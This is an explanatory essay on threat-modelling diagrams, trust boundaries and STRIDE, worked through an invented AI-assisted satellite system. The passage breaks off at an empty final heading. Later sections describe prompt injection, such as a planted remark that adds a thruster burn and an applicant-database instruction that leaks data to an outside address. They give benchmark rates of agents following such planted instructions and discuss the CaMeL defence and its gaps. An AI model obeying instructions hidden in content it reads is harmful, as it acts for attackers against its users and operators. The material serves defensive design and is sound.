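# Architecture and data-flow diagrams for AI systems: trust boundaries, privileges and independent safeguards

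## Diagrams, trust boundaries and command paths explained

An architecture diagram shows the parts of a system and where they run. A data-flow diagram shows the data that moves between those parts, and the people and outside systems at either end. Engineers draw both while designing a system, and assessors read them afterwards. An assessor is anyone who judges a system's safety or security from its documents, such as a regulator, an auditor or a review board.

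An assessor uses a diagram largely to find where trouble could enter a system and how far it could spread. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) describes this work at Microsoft, where one large project had over 1,400 completed and reviewed diagrams. Development teams drew the diagrams and security experts reviewed them later, though sometimes a developer drew one during the review meeting to show how they thought the system worked. The experts assumed that an attacker who cannot send a system data or otherwise interact with it cannot attack it. They therefore looked for entry points, the interfaces between the system and the rest of the world, and traced the attacker's data inwards from there. If a diagram omits an entry point, reviewers will not trace data from it, and Abi-Antoun and colleagues warn that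 such gaps weaken the analysis. A regulator is probably worse placed than those reviewers, because they had the developer in the room.

Leaving something out of a diagram can look reasonable at the time. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes a fictional company that wants to collect accounting files from its sales staff, analyse them on a server and produce weekly reports. In the first diagram, the results go into a database and nobody reads them. The customer had never mentioned a reader, and a designer might well call that part "out of scope". Hernan and colleagues insist on drawing the reader anyway, and they later point out that people with legitimate access to the database may be attackers.

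### Four symbols from the 1970s

Data-flow diagrams come from structured analysis, a method software engineers developed in the 1970s for describing what a system has to do before anyone programs it. The usual alternative was a long prose specification. *Just Enough Structured Analysis* (Yourdon, 2006) describes a New York bank whose analysts wrote one so long that the typing pool needed two weeks to type it. The users had a week to comment but sent no comments, and the analysts froze the text. Three weeks later, six users said they had finished reading it and had a few changes.

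A data-flow diagram was meant to fit on one page. The notation appeared in work by Stevens, Myers and Constantine in 1974 and in a book by Yourdon and Constantine in 1975. According to the University of St Andrews' *Data-flow diagrams*, it became widely used for analysis after Tom DeMarco published his book on structured analysis. Yourdon traces the notation to graph theory and adds that operations researchers had been drawing similar work-flow models of organisations for decades.

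A data-flow diagram has four elements. An external entity is a person, organisation or system outside the designers' control, and its symbol is a rectangle. A process, usually a running program, turns inputs into outputs, and its symbol is a circle. A data store is data at rest, in a database, a file or even a card index, and its symbol is a pair of parallel lines. A data flow is data in motion, and its symbol is an arrow labelled with the data it carries.

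An assessor can check the few rules for joining these elements without knowing the system. A store is passive, so data leaves it only when a process fetches it, and a person can write to it only through a process. Hernan and colleagues call the mistake of forgetting that process "psychokinesis as a data transport". Labels also matter because they can show whether data has been checked. In one of Yourdon's examples, a telephone number enters a checking process as PHONE-NUMBER and leaves it as VALID-PHONE-NUMBER. The digits are the same, but the rest of the system can rely on them only after the check, and the same difference separates a proposed command from an accepted one.

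A data-flow diagram leaves out any dealings between two external entities. If those dealings matter, Yourdon argues, the entities are part of the system and the analyst should redraw them as processes. This matters for AI systems that depend on outside companies, because a diagram that shows a cloud provider as a plain rectangle omits the provider's own suppliers, staff and connections.

The textbooks differ on smaller points. Abi-Antoun and colleagues want two arrows for a two-way exchange, while Yourdon allows a single arrow with two heads. O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems*, a book chapter for practitioners, describes all the shapes as conventions that grew out of practice, with no official standard. Even people who know the notation can therefore misread a diagram that has no legend.

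Data-flow diagrams leave out order and timing by design. Kozar (1997), in *Representing Systems With Data Flow Diagrams*, compares the diagram to a road map, which shows every road but no starting point, timetable or rule for choosing a route. Yourdon concedes that the arrows don't show whether the receiving process requested the data, in what sequence several inputs arrive, or how many of them go into one output. The sequence may matter more to a safety assessor than anything the diagram shows, for instance when a check has to finish before the action it is supposed to prevent. A sequence diagram does show the order, with time running down the page, and the O'Reilly chapter reports some debate among security practitioners over whether it is the more important of the two diagrams.

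### Trust boundaries and levels

Security engineers use data-flow diagrams for threat modelling, the practice of searching a design for ways to attack it. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, explains that this notation was chosen because it is easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve the flow of data through a system. The engineers added a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, which is a dotted line or box separating different levels of privilege. Once the boundaries are drawn, they go through the elements one by one and ask which kinds of attack apply to each.

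Other definitions are a little wider. Microsoft's *threat modeling once again* puts a boundary wherever one component does not trust the component on the other side, which can happen even when both run at the same privilege level. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, lists typical places for a boundary, including between the public internet and a private network and between two virtual machines. A call across such a boundary often needs authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which establishes what the caller may do. The O'Reilly chapter reserves the symbol for groups of components that trust one another equally, and recommends a written note where trust runs in only one direction. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that trust boundaries are perhaps the most subjective part of the notation, because trust depends on the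 task, as when people trust a dentist to treat their teeth but not to change their spark plugs.

A complete diagram of a real system would be unreadable, so analysts draw it in levels. Yourdon compares this to an atlas, which opens with a map of the whole country and then gives each state its own page. The top level is the context diagram, which shows the entire system as a single circle with the external entities around it. A Level-0 diagram breaks that circle into its main processes, and Level-1 and Level-2 diagrams break those down further where the security of a part depends on the detail. Every flow to or from an external entity on the context diagram appears again on the level below, as Kozar notes of his own example. A missing external entity is easiest to spot on the context diagram because it contains almost nothing else.

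Yourdon wants at most about half a dozen processes on a sheet, but Shostack gives 10 to 150 elements as the typical size of a diagram at Microsoft. Abi-Antoun and colleagues report that developers do not use the levels rigorously in practice. Shostack also says that many teams worked from the bottom up, with each "feature crew" modelling the feature it was building. Such drawings could easily omit a connection that belongs to nobody's feature.

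### What exists and what moves

Architecture diagrams and data-flow diagrams are easy to confuse because they share many of their boxes. An architecture diagram shows which programs run on which machines, and in whose building or cloud account. Engineers call this assignment of functions to places "allocation". A data-flow diagram shows what data moves, and it can stay the same even if someone moves a program to another continent.

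In the sales system of Hernan and colleagues, an arrow runs from the analysis process to the database, and a reader will tend to assume that both are on one machine. If the database is on a remote machine, the arrow stands for a network connection, which very likely faces much the same threats as the connection that brings in files from the sales staff over the internet. The data-flow diagram doesn't show where the database is. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, count this lack of deployment information among the notation's main weaknesses. They mention the deployment diagrams of UML, a standard family of software drawings, as one existing way to record that information.

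An architecture diagram alone may not show what a connection does. A line between two servers could represent a nightly backup or one server's ability to shut down the other. Microsoft asks teams for an overview consisting of diagrams and tables, including at least a data-flow diagram, and recommends labeling each arrow with the data type and transfer protocol.

### An invented satellite system

The following Earth-observation satellite is invented, but its combination of AI onboard, on the ground and in the cloud is meant to be plausible.

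Onboard, a model called the planner takes in images and sensor readings and proposes manoeuvres to point the camera or fire the thrusters. A command checker compares each proposal with a file of limits and can refuse it. Flight control carries out whatever the checker accepts. On the ground, a language model reads collision warnings from an outside service and drafts sequences of commands to avoid the other object. An operator approves or rejects each draft, and software called mission control transmits the approved ones to the satellite, where they pass through the same checker. In the cloud, a pipeline trains updated versions of the planner's model on stored images and telemetry (the satellite's reports on its own condition) and ships them. The company that supplied mission control has a remote support link to it, which its engineers use to install updates, change settings and look for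 faults.

| Element | Kind | Place | Data it sends, by flow number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning service | External entity | Outside | 1: collision warnings to the drafting model |
| Drafting model | Process | Ground | 2: draft command sequences to the operator |
| Operator | External entity | Ground | 3: approved sequences and new limits to mission control |
| Mission control | Process | Ground | 4: telemetry to the operator; 5: approved sequences to the command checker; 6: new limits to the limits file; 12: images and telemetry to the archive; 15: model updates to the model store; 18: logs to the supplier |
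| Limits file | Data store | Onboard | 7: current limits to the command checker |
| Planner | Process | Onboard | 8: proposed manoeuvres to the command checker |
| Command checker | Process | Onboard | 9: accepted manoeuvres and sequences to flight control |
| Flight control | Process | Onboard | 10: images and sensor readings to the planner; 11: images and telemetry to mission control |
| Archive | Data store | Cloud | 13: training data to the training pipeline |
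| Training pipeline | Process | Cloud | 14: model updates to mission control |
| Model store | Data store | Onboard | 16: current model to the planner |
| Supplier | External entity | Outside | 17: software updates, settings and debugging commands to mission control |

The customers who buy the images are left out to keep the example small. An assessor of a real mission would want them back.

An identity is the account, key or certificate under which a person or program acts, such as the operator's login. A privilege is what an identity is allowed to read, change or command. Mission control, for example, needs privileges to send commands to the satellite and to replace the limits file and the planner's model. The arrows alone do not show identities or privileges, so a flow labelled "new limits" does not show whose account can start it.

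A command path is the chain of components through which a decision becomes a physical or digital action. The satellite has a short one, from the planner through the command checker to flight control, and a longer one that starts with the drafting model and passes through the operator and mission control before reaching the same checker. A safeguard is a component on the path that can block or override a command, such as the command checker. A safeguard is independent only if the source of the command cannot bypass or alter it and a failure of that source cannot disable it. A monitor watches behaviour and reports or reacts when something crosses a limit. No component in the table is a monitor, although an operator who watches the telemetry does part of a monitor's job.

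Maintenance access is any route for updating, configuring, debugging or repairing a component. It includes the supplier's link, and also the route that carries new models to the satellite, even though that route looks like ordinary data traffic.

A team in a hurry might draw the system as follows. Square brackets mark external entities, round brackets mark processes, equals signs mark data stores, and the numbers match the flows in the table.

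```
[Warning service] --1--> (Drafting model) --2--> [Operator]


|    ^
 =Archive= --13--> (Training pipeline)             3    4
     ^                      |                      |    |
     12                     14                     |    |
     |                      v                      v    |
(                      Mission control                      )
     |                |          |                 ^
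     15               6          5                 11
     v                v          |                 |
=Model store=   =Limits file=    |                 |
     |                |          |                 |
     16               7          |                 |
     v                v          v                 |
 (Planner) --8--> ( Command checker ) --9--> (Flight control)
     ^                                             |
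     |                                             |
     +---------------------10----------------------+
```

The drawing has no trust boundaries yet, and it omits the supplier and flows 17 and 18. This is an easy mistake because the supplier's engineers connect only when something needs fixing, and the team was thinking of a normal day in orbit. The usual checks of form would not catch it, since every store has a process that writes to it and another that reads from it, and every process has at least one arrow in and one arrow out, as Yourdon requires. A reviewer who traced each outside connection on the page would examine the warning service and the operator, but would have no reason to ask who else can log in to mission control.

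## The view that a diagram should show where trust changes

The hasty drawing of the satellite has no trust boundaries, but a team could add them in a few minutes by drawing a line around each place to separate the satellite, the ground station, the cloud account and the outside companies. Nine of the 18 flows in the full table cross one of these lines (1, 5, 6, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17 and 18). The team might also draw a short line across flow 2, because the operator should not accept the drafting model's output unchecked, and another across flow 8, because the command checker is there to check the planner's output. An assessor can then examine these eleven flows first and leave the other seven for later.

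### The case for a small diagram

Shostack begins his case for this kind of diagram with its users. Security experts are scarce, so Microsoft's method had to suit engineers with "a modicum of security expertise". He assumed that most practitioners there had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years, and he once met an entire security team that spoke the jargon fluently but had never taken a class. He also wanted the builders to do the work themselves because it teaches them how their product's security is supposed to work.

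One earlier version of the method had nine steps and others had as many as 11. Shostack thought non-experts almost certainly could not do a step such as "determine threat types". The version he describes has four steps: draw the diagram, list the threats, decide what to do about each, and check the result. He is wary of additions that look obviously useful. Microsoft once added a risk-scoring scheme called DREAD because threat modelling seemed to need one, but he thought it produced numbers on undefined scales.

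Trust boundaries also help engineers look for threats without having to imagine being an attacker. Microsoft used to advise engineers to "think like an attacker", which meant nothing to many of them. An arrow that crosses a trust boundary is easier to work with, because an engineer can point to it and ask who is on the other side, what they could send and what the receiving program would do with it.

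Shostack + Friends' *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, a blog post, applies the same approach to AI with sketches of only a few elements each. Two of them separate threats to a machine-learning tool, such as theft of the model, from threats that come from it, such as a phishing email written with it. Three more show where training data comes from, including one about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that took in racist material from Twitter. The post says this sketch probably gets Tay's training wrong, but the important point is that nothing in it checks the quality of the data. The satellite has the same gap, since flow 13 runs straight from the archive to the training pipeline.

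None of this proves that the method finds most flaws. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approach was right, Shostack replied that he made no such claim, and that methods are only more or less useful. His evidence is a decade of practice at one company, where named people had to sign off each model's trust boundaries as complete. An outside assessor may have only the diagram, without that sign-off.

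### STRIDE on one flow

Once the boundaries are in place, the engineer needs a list of things that can go wrong at them. Microsoft's list is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure is letting data reach people who should not see it.
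- Denial of service is making a system unavailable or too slow to use.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining the power to do something one has no right to do.

An analyst doesn't have to ask all six questions about every symbol. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard analysed past vulnerabilities at Microsoft, and their work led to a method that assigns each type of symbol the threats it tends to face. In the usual chart, external entities face spoofing and repudiation. Flows and stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes face all six threats. Shostack adds repudiation for stores that hold logs, because an attacker may want to delete the evidence. He also says the chart reflects the problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and that other organisations might need a different one.

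Flow 1, which carries collision warnings to the drafting model, is a good example because it starts outside the mission's control. The table covers the sender, the arrow and, in the last row, the receiver.

| Threat | Element | What it could look like | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Warning service | Someone else sends warnings in the service's name | Check a certificate |
| Repudiation | Warning service | The service denies sending a warning that led to a wasted manoeuvre | Keep signed copies |
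| Tampering | Flow 1 | Someone alters the time of a close approach on the way | Sign each message |
| Information disclosure | Flow 1 | An eavesdropper learns which objects worry the mission | Encrypt the connection |
| Denial of service | Flow 1 | A flood of junk delays a real warning | Limit traffic, keep a second source |
| Elevation of privilege | Drafting model | A sender who may only report collisions gets the model to draft commands | None that is standard for a language model |

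Shostack ranks the possible responses to a threat from best to worst: redesign the system, apply a standard protection, use a custom protection with caution, or accept the risk. Standard protections for the first five rows existed long before language models. The last row has none, so the team has to go back to redesigning the system.

### When text acts as an instruction

An attacker has to find a bug to elevate privileges through flow 1 in an ordinary program, because the program keeps its own instructions apart from the data it reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) lists some of the barriers that enforce this separation. For example, a processor can block anything in memory reserved for data from running, and a parameterised database query treats whatever a user types as a value, even if it looks like a command.

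A language model has no such barrier. It receives a single text, called the prompt or context, and produces its answer from all of it. That text contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the application has fetched. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes conversation and instruction as a single input stream. The developer can label a passage as data, but the label is just more text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences of this kind rely on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee.

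Security researchers call an attack on this weakness prompt injection. An attacker can inject an instruction directly, by typing it to the model, or indirectly, by hiding it in an email, web page or other content that the model will read while doing a task for someone else.

Prompt injection undermines an assumption behind data-flow diagrams, which is that they can leave out control flow, the choice and order of a program's actions. Leaving it out did little harm while an arrow labelled "collision warnings" could carry only facts about collisions. But suppose each warning has a free-text field for remarks, and someone has written there that every avoidance manoeuvre should include a second thruster burn. If the drafting model adds the second burn, flow 1 has carried a command, although the diagram shows it as data.

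An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can act. It follows only some of the instructions it receives, whereas a processor runs every valid one, so Mostafavi goes too far in concluding that any text an agent retrieves amounts to executable code. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) measured how often agents follow instructions that attackers have planted in the task material, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Agents without a defence, built on 15 models that anyone can download, carried out the planted instruction in 2,322 of 13,935 attempts, or about one in six.

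Stronger models resisted the attacks much better when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a version of the same benchmark. The attacks succeeded in 1.5% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against reading zero as immunity, because people who adapted their attacks in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model it covered. An attacker trying to move a satellite would presumably adapt their attacks too.

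Drawing a boundary around the whole application does little about this. Suppose the team puts one dotted box around the ground system and checks the signature of every warning at its edge. The warning with the hostile remark comes from the real service over the real connection, so it passes. It then enters the same context as the operator's instructions, and no later component tells the two apart. That boundary is in the right place for spoofing and tampering, but for elevation of privilege, trust changes further in, where the application assembles the prompt. Microsoft calls this assembly "a first-class security boundary" and reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

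### Boundaries inside an AI system

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and places a boundary wherever content, authority or state moves between parties with different levels of trust or privilege. Shostack's definition mentions only privilege. Including state matters because an agent can save something today and act on it next month. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) marks five boundaries around a narrower kind of system, which searches the web and writes reports. The table compares the main proposals with the satellite.

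| Boundary | Who proposes it | Where it falls on the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content to context | Both | Flow 1, at the point where the warning joins the prompt |
| Memory to session | Truong-Le and colleagues | Nowhere yet, but it would appear if the drafting model kept notes on past warnings |
| Agent to tool | Truong-Le and colleagues | Nowhere directly, because the operator stands between the model and mission control |
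| Agent to agent | Truong-Le and colleagues; Luo and colleagues include it in the next row | Nowhere yet, but a second model that summarised drafts would create one |
| Content already read to the next step of the plan | Luo and colleagues | Inside the drafting model, if it can look up more data |
| Output to reader | Luo and colleagues | Flow 2 |

The two lists differ most in how they treat people. Luo and colleagues place a boundary between the user and the agent, because the user may be the attacker, and another between the finished report and whoever relies on it. Truong-Le and colleagues include neither among their key boundaries, though they include one between public registries of add-ons and the developers who install from them. For the satellite, omitting the boundary between the report and its reader seems to matter more, because the operator is the last person to see a draft before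 mission control transmits it.

Luo and colleagues also point out a loop that ordinary diagrams don't show, in which the content an agent has read determines what it looks for next. They found that content can steer an agent this way even when it contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

Memory creates a different difficulty because hostile text can enter a system at one time and take effect at another, sometimes in another component, as in many of the attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues collected. A reviewer who traces current warnings through the diagram could miss hostile text stored earlier. The diagram can at least show the store and mark the flow out of it as untrusted. Even a known boundary may not have a working defence. Among 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard in the literature, Truong-Le and colleagues found that researchers had directly assessed only 278.

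The satellite drawing shows the drafting model as a single circle, but several of these boundaries lie inside it. A Level-1 diagram would break that circle into the developer's instructions, the incoming warning, the step that joins them into a prompt and the model itself, with a boundary between the warning and the joining step. Shostack's small diagram can therefore accommodate a language model if a second diagram supplies this detail.

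### Why a draft deserves no more trust than the warning behind it

Suppose the drafting model reads the developer's fixed instructions and the operator's preferences, both written by mission staff, and a warning written by an outsider. The draft depends on all three. Nobody can tell from a line of the draft which input produced it, so the only safe assumption is that the warning could have produced any of it.

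Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, turn this assumption into a rule that software can apply. Every value in a program carries a label for its origin, and the labels have a strict order. Fixed text in the program is the most trusted (call it rank 0), followed by the user's request (1), output from outside tools (2) and anything that a language model has extracted from untrusted text (3). A value that depends on several others takes the highest rank among them. For the satellite this gives:

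rank(draft) ≥ max(rank(instructions), rank(preferences), rank(warning)) = max(0, 1, 2) = 2

The same reasoning moves the draft to rank 3, because the language model that writes it has also read the warning. The rank describes where the draft came from, not its quality, and most drafts will probably be good.

A check can restore some trust, but only for what it covers. Shostack makes this point about ordinary data. A program may have validated data as a well-formed email message, for example, but that doesn't make it trustworthy for anything else. Similarly, a sequence that passes the command checker is within the limits but may still waste fuel on a pointless burn.

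The operator's approval has the same weakness. If the screen shows only the draft, the operator may approve the second burn because it looks routine. Shostack considers how to model people an open problem and attributes attacks such as phishing to its neglect. A diagram could help a little by labelling flow 3 "sequences compared with the original warning" instead of the vaguer "approved sequences", provided the operator actually makes that comparison.

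The rule is severe because it marks every output as untrusted when a model reads everything in one context. A team in a hurry will be tempted to ignore a label that never changes. A more useful design would let some parts of the output keep a higher level of trust than others.

### CaMeL: keeping control apart from data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a design of this kind. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models, one that can act and one that can read.

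The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the untrusted content. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out the whole task before the system opens any email or web page. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. The program calls the quarantined model like any other function, for instance to extract an address from a message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores whatever the quarantined model returns, without passing it to the privileged model.

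Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which a program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a meeting reminder to that address. An instruction planted in the channel cannot add a step, because the program is already written, but it can still change the address. To guard against this, the interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy could block sending anything to an address from an untrusted message, but it would then also block this task when nobody has tampered with the messages.

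With this design, the satellite's drafting model becomes two models and an interpreter:

```
[Operator] --request--> (Privileged model)
  ^                             |
  2                          program
  |                             v
  +--------- (            Interpreter            )
                 ^                   |      ^
                 1                 text   values
- - - - - - - - -| - - - - - - - - - | - - -| - - -  trust boundary
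                 |                   v      |
         [Warning service]      (Quarantined model)
```

The operator gives a standing request to draft an avoidance manoeuvre for each new warning. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the warning, has the quarantined model extract the time and distance of the closest approach, calculates a manoeuvre and fills in a draft. Only the quarantined model receives the remark about a second burn, and the program has no step for adding one. A false distance could still lead to a needless manoeuvre. An assessor can see from the drawing that the list of commands in the draft now comes from trusted sources but the numbers do not.

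### What the boundary costs

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in current benchmarks. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single small model. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks among teams of agents and protected each agent with CaMeL. They configured no policies, so their result comes only from the separation of the two models.

The protection slows agents down, uses more tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure use) and, above all, reduces the number of tasks completed. *ToolFence* (2026) and *AttriGuard* (2026) report the delay on AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives token counts for agents that operate a computer as a person would.

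| Source | Measurement | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Successful attacks, 15 models | 16.66% | 0.14% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Successful attacks on teams of agents, average of 5 models | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Tasks completed with no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 |
| *ToolFence* | Time per task, 200 cases | 6.31 s | 81.7 s |
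| *AttriGuard* | Time per task under attack, two models | 11.5 s and 14.2 s | 165.5 s and 105.4 s |
| *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* | Output tokens, 17 tasks | 13,120 | 456,105 |

Xu and colleagues, *ToolFence* and *AttriGuard* each present a rival defence to CaMeL, so their results may be biased against it. The two sets of timings still roughly agree, at seven to fourteen times the normal delay. The loss of completed tasks depends much more on the model. Thirteen of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues used are small, and small models often fail to write the programs CaMeL needs. With eight of the 15, more than 15% of attempts produced no working program, and with one of them 68% did. Within the Gemma 4 family, this failure rate fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased.

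Stronger models lose less performance with CaMeL, but they still lose some. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as having "comparable task performance", which seems too favorable given these results.

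Most of the lost tasks fail because the privileged model has to plan before it has read anything. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe cases in which an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for nearby ones instead, and the program continued. On the satellite, this could lead to a manoeuvre calculated for the wrong object. Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model also prevents that model from noticing honest mistakes in the text.

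These failures are at least safer than those of Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes the list of permitted actions. A bad list lets attacks through, whereas a bad CaMeL program usually just fails to complete the task. When Xu and colleagues compared the two, 676 attacks succeeded against Progent. The satellite's operator can write a sequence by hand if no draft arrives, and a two-minute delay is probably tolerable when a collision warning comes hours ahead. An assistant that has to answer customers within seconds would be harder to build this way.

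CaMeL's barrier also has known gaps:

- Its interpreter can lose track of indirect influence. If a program sets a flag to "yes" only when a warning contains a certain word, the flag may keep a trusted label, because "yes" is fixed text in the program.
- Untrusted data can still choose between branches that the program already contains.
- A policy judges one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues developed CaMeLoT partly because some requirements cover a whole run, such as a rule that the satellite must return to its normal orbit after every avoidance manoeuvre.
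- CaMeL's designers fix the policies for everyone, as Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. This suits a single satellite mission better than a product whose users want different things.

The barrier can also fail when protected agents pass messages to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the same information to an outside address. The first agent fetched the records, and the coordinating agent had them summarised without exposing them to its planning model. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email to the outside address.

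Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and draw the general rule that information must not gain trust merely by passing from one agent to another. Their remedy gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. No attack in their benchmark then succeeded, and on AssetOpsBench the change lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. If the satellite team adds a second model to summarise drafts for the operator, its diagram should likewise show two arrows between the models, because a single arrow would not show whether the text of a warning can reach the second model as an instruction.

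## The view that it should also show identities, privileges and location

The dashed lines that the team added to the satellite drawing all look the same but mean two different things. The lines around each place show where the parts are, and the short lines across flows 2 and 8 show that the receiver should check what arrives.

The difference matters for flow 3, which carries the operator's approvals and new limits to mission control. Both ends are on the ground, so the flow crosses no line, and a reviewer who starts with the eleven flows that do would leave it for later. But someone who stole an operator's login could use flow 3 to change the limits that the command checker enforces. A team that drew its lines by privilege would have marked this flow, because mission control has privileges that the operator lacks.

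Sion and colleagues attribute this kind of confusion to the notation itself. In their view, data-flow diagrams lack four things a threat model needs: precise security concepts, a data model, information about dependencies on lower layers of technology, and deployment information.

### What a dashed line can mean

Sion and colleagues give the example of a hospital information system that copies patients' data to a cloud service. The diagram has dashed boxes around the hospital and the health cloud, and a smaller one around the storage inside the cloud. The two large boxes show deployment, and the small one marks a different level of privilege. The box around the health cloud can also express the assumption that the attacker is outside it, but Sion and colleagues point out that this assumption may not hold for the hospital's box. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly advises makers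 of medical devices to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages on it.

| Meaning of the line | What a reader may conclude | Example on the satellite drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege or trust level | The two sides may do different things | The line across flow 8, between the planner and the command checker |
| Assumption about the attacker | The attacker cannot reach anything inside | The line around the satellite, if the team assumes nobody can tamper with it in orbit |
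| Shared network or place | The parts inside run together | The line around the ground station |

A reader who mistakes the last meaning for the one above it will conclude that the ground station is free of attackers, even though the supplier's support link connects directly to it.

Shostack replied to the paper in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* and proposed a fourth meaning. He holds that a trust boundary also shows that some control separates two principals, which are people or programs acting under their own identities. The control, such as a login check or a filter, makes the boundary real. In his example, a server's clients distrust one another and want the server to keep their data apart, but once the data has crossed the boundary they have to trust the server or rely on encryption.

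Shostack regards all four meanings as facets of one thing. With his version, an assessor can test a drawing by naming the control at every line. Of the eleven flows that cross a line on the satellite drawing, only flows 2, 5 and 8 end at a person or program whose job is to check what arrives. The other eight may also have controls, such as a signature check on the radio link, but none appear in the drawing or the table of flows.

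### What an arrow leaves out

A data-flow diagram describes data only by the labels on its arrows. On the hospital diagram, two arrows are labelled "health data", but the diagram doesn't show whether they carry the same data or how sensitive it is. Another arrow carries a database query, a set of instructions for the database to run, but it looks like every other arrow. Sion and colleagues blame this confusion of data with code for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, and for EFAIL, a weakness in encrypted email. Prompt injection involves the same confusion, though their paper predates the current concern about it. The structured analysts of the 1970s kept a data dictionary, a list that defined each item of data, but threat modellers adopted the diagrams without it.

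The diagram also shows a system at only one level of abstraction. In the hospital example, TLS, the usual encryption for web connections, keeps the patients' data confidential on its way to the cloud, and the hospital's own program adds no encryption. The label "(encrypted)" on the arrow doesn't show which layer provides the protection, so a later engineer could replace the connection without realising that this removes the encryption.

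*Standards and Schematics for Intelligent Extensible Mission Architectures in Space*, a NASA paper by Gizzi, Gibson and colleagues, proposes a message format in which satellites and ground systems exchange lists of their states, available actions and constraints. In one example, a satellite photographs a cloud that could come from a wildfire but cannot send the picture to the ground. It asks a second satellite, which has a thermal camera, to observe the place and send the result down. The message contains a marker that it is a request, the two actions and a time limit of 20 seconds, but no sender or signature. The format is meant to be minimal and to work over any communication protocol, so the radio layer may well authenticate the sender. An assessor who saw only an arrow labelled "observation request" could not tell whether it does.

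Trust boundaries can stand in for deployment information, but they also have other meanings, so Sion and colleagues warn that a team may waste effort on protections where they aren't needed. They argue that the missing information is at best written down as a list of assumptions and at worst remembered only by the people who attended the meeting, in which case another team that repeats the analysis will reach different results. Their position paper has one worked example, which shows that the gaps exist but doesn't measure how many threats people overlook because of them.

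### How much is enough

The title of their paper asks whether data-flow diagrams are enough. Shostack recommends the paper but objects to the question, because it implies that one standard of "enough" suits everyone. A sketch may be enough for five engineers who built the system and can ask one another about it, but probably not for a regulator.

Sion and colleagues are closer to Shostack than this exchange suggests. They accept that people use the notation because it is simple, and that any richer language will be harder to adopt. They doubt that one language can suit every system, and they expect an informal one to be enough for some. But they deny that a plain diagram can support an analysis that others can repeat. An assessor needs a repeatable analysis, so their case seems stronger than Shostack's on this point.

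*Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, 2020), which Shostack and Sion co-wrote, proposes a compromise. Its starting rule is that the diagram should not become more visually complicated, so the extra information goes into separate models that software links to the diagram. The paper describes three hypothetical users of one diagram: the person who draws it to show how she thinks the system works, an engineer who reads it and asks for changes, and a modeller who needs it to be precise enough for a computer to analyse.

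The pilot study concerns a water company whose technician updates the software that controls remote equipment such as pumps. The diagram had seven flows, and the models linked to it described the technician as overworked and listed the system's goals and the obstacles to them. The analysis software traced five sequences of flows through the diagram and flagged four of them for problems that the diagram doesn't show. All four began with a demanding task that a hurried person could get wrong, and in one of them nobody had dealt with the possibility of an alarm failing to go out, which was also a reason for flagging it.

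Explaining seven arrows took a set of models with 28 goals and 17 obstacles, and Faily and colleagues concede that small teams may not have the resources to maintain the models. A team can follow the same rule with less work by leaving the drawing as it is, numbering each flow, and recording everything else in a table under that number.

### A record for each flow

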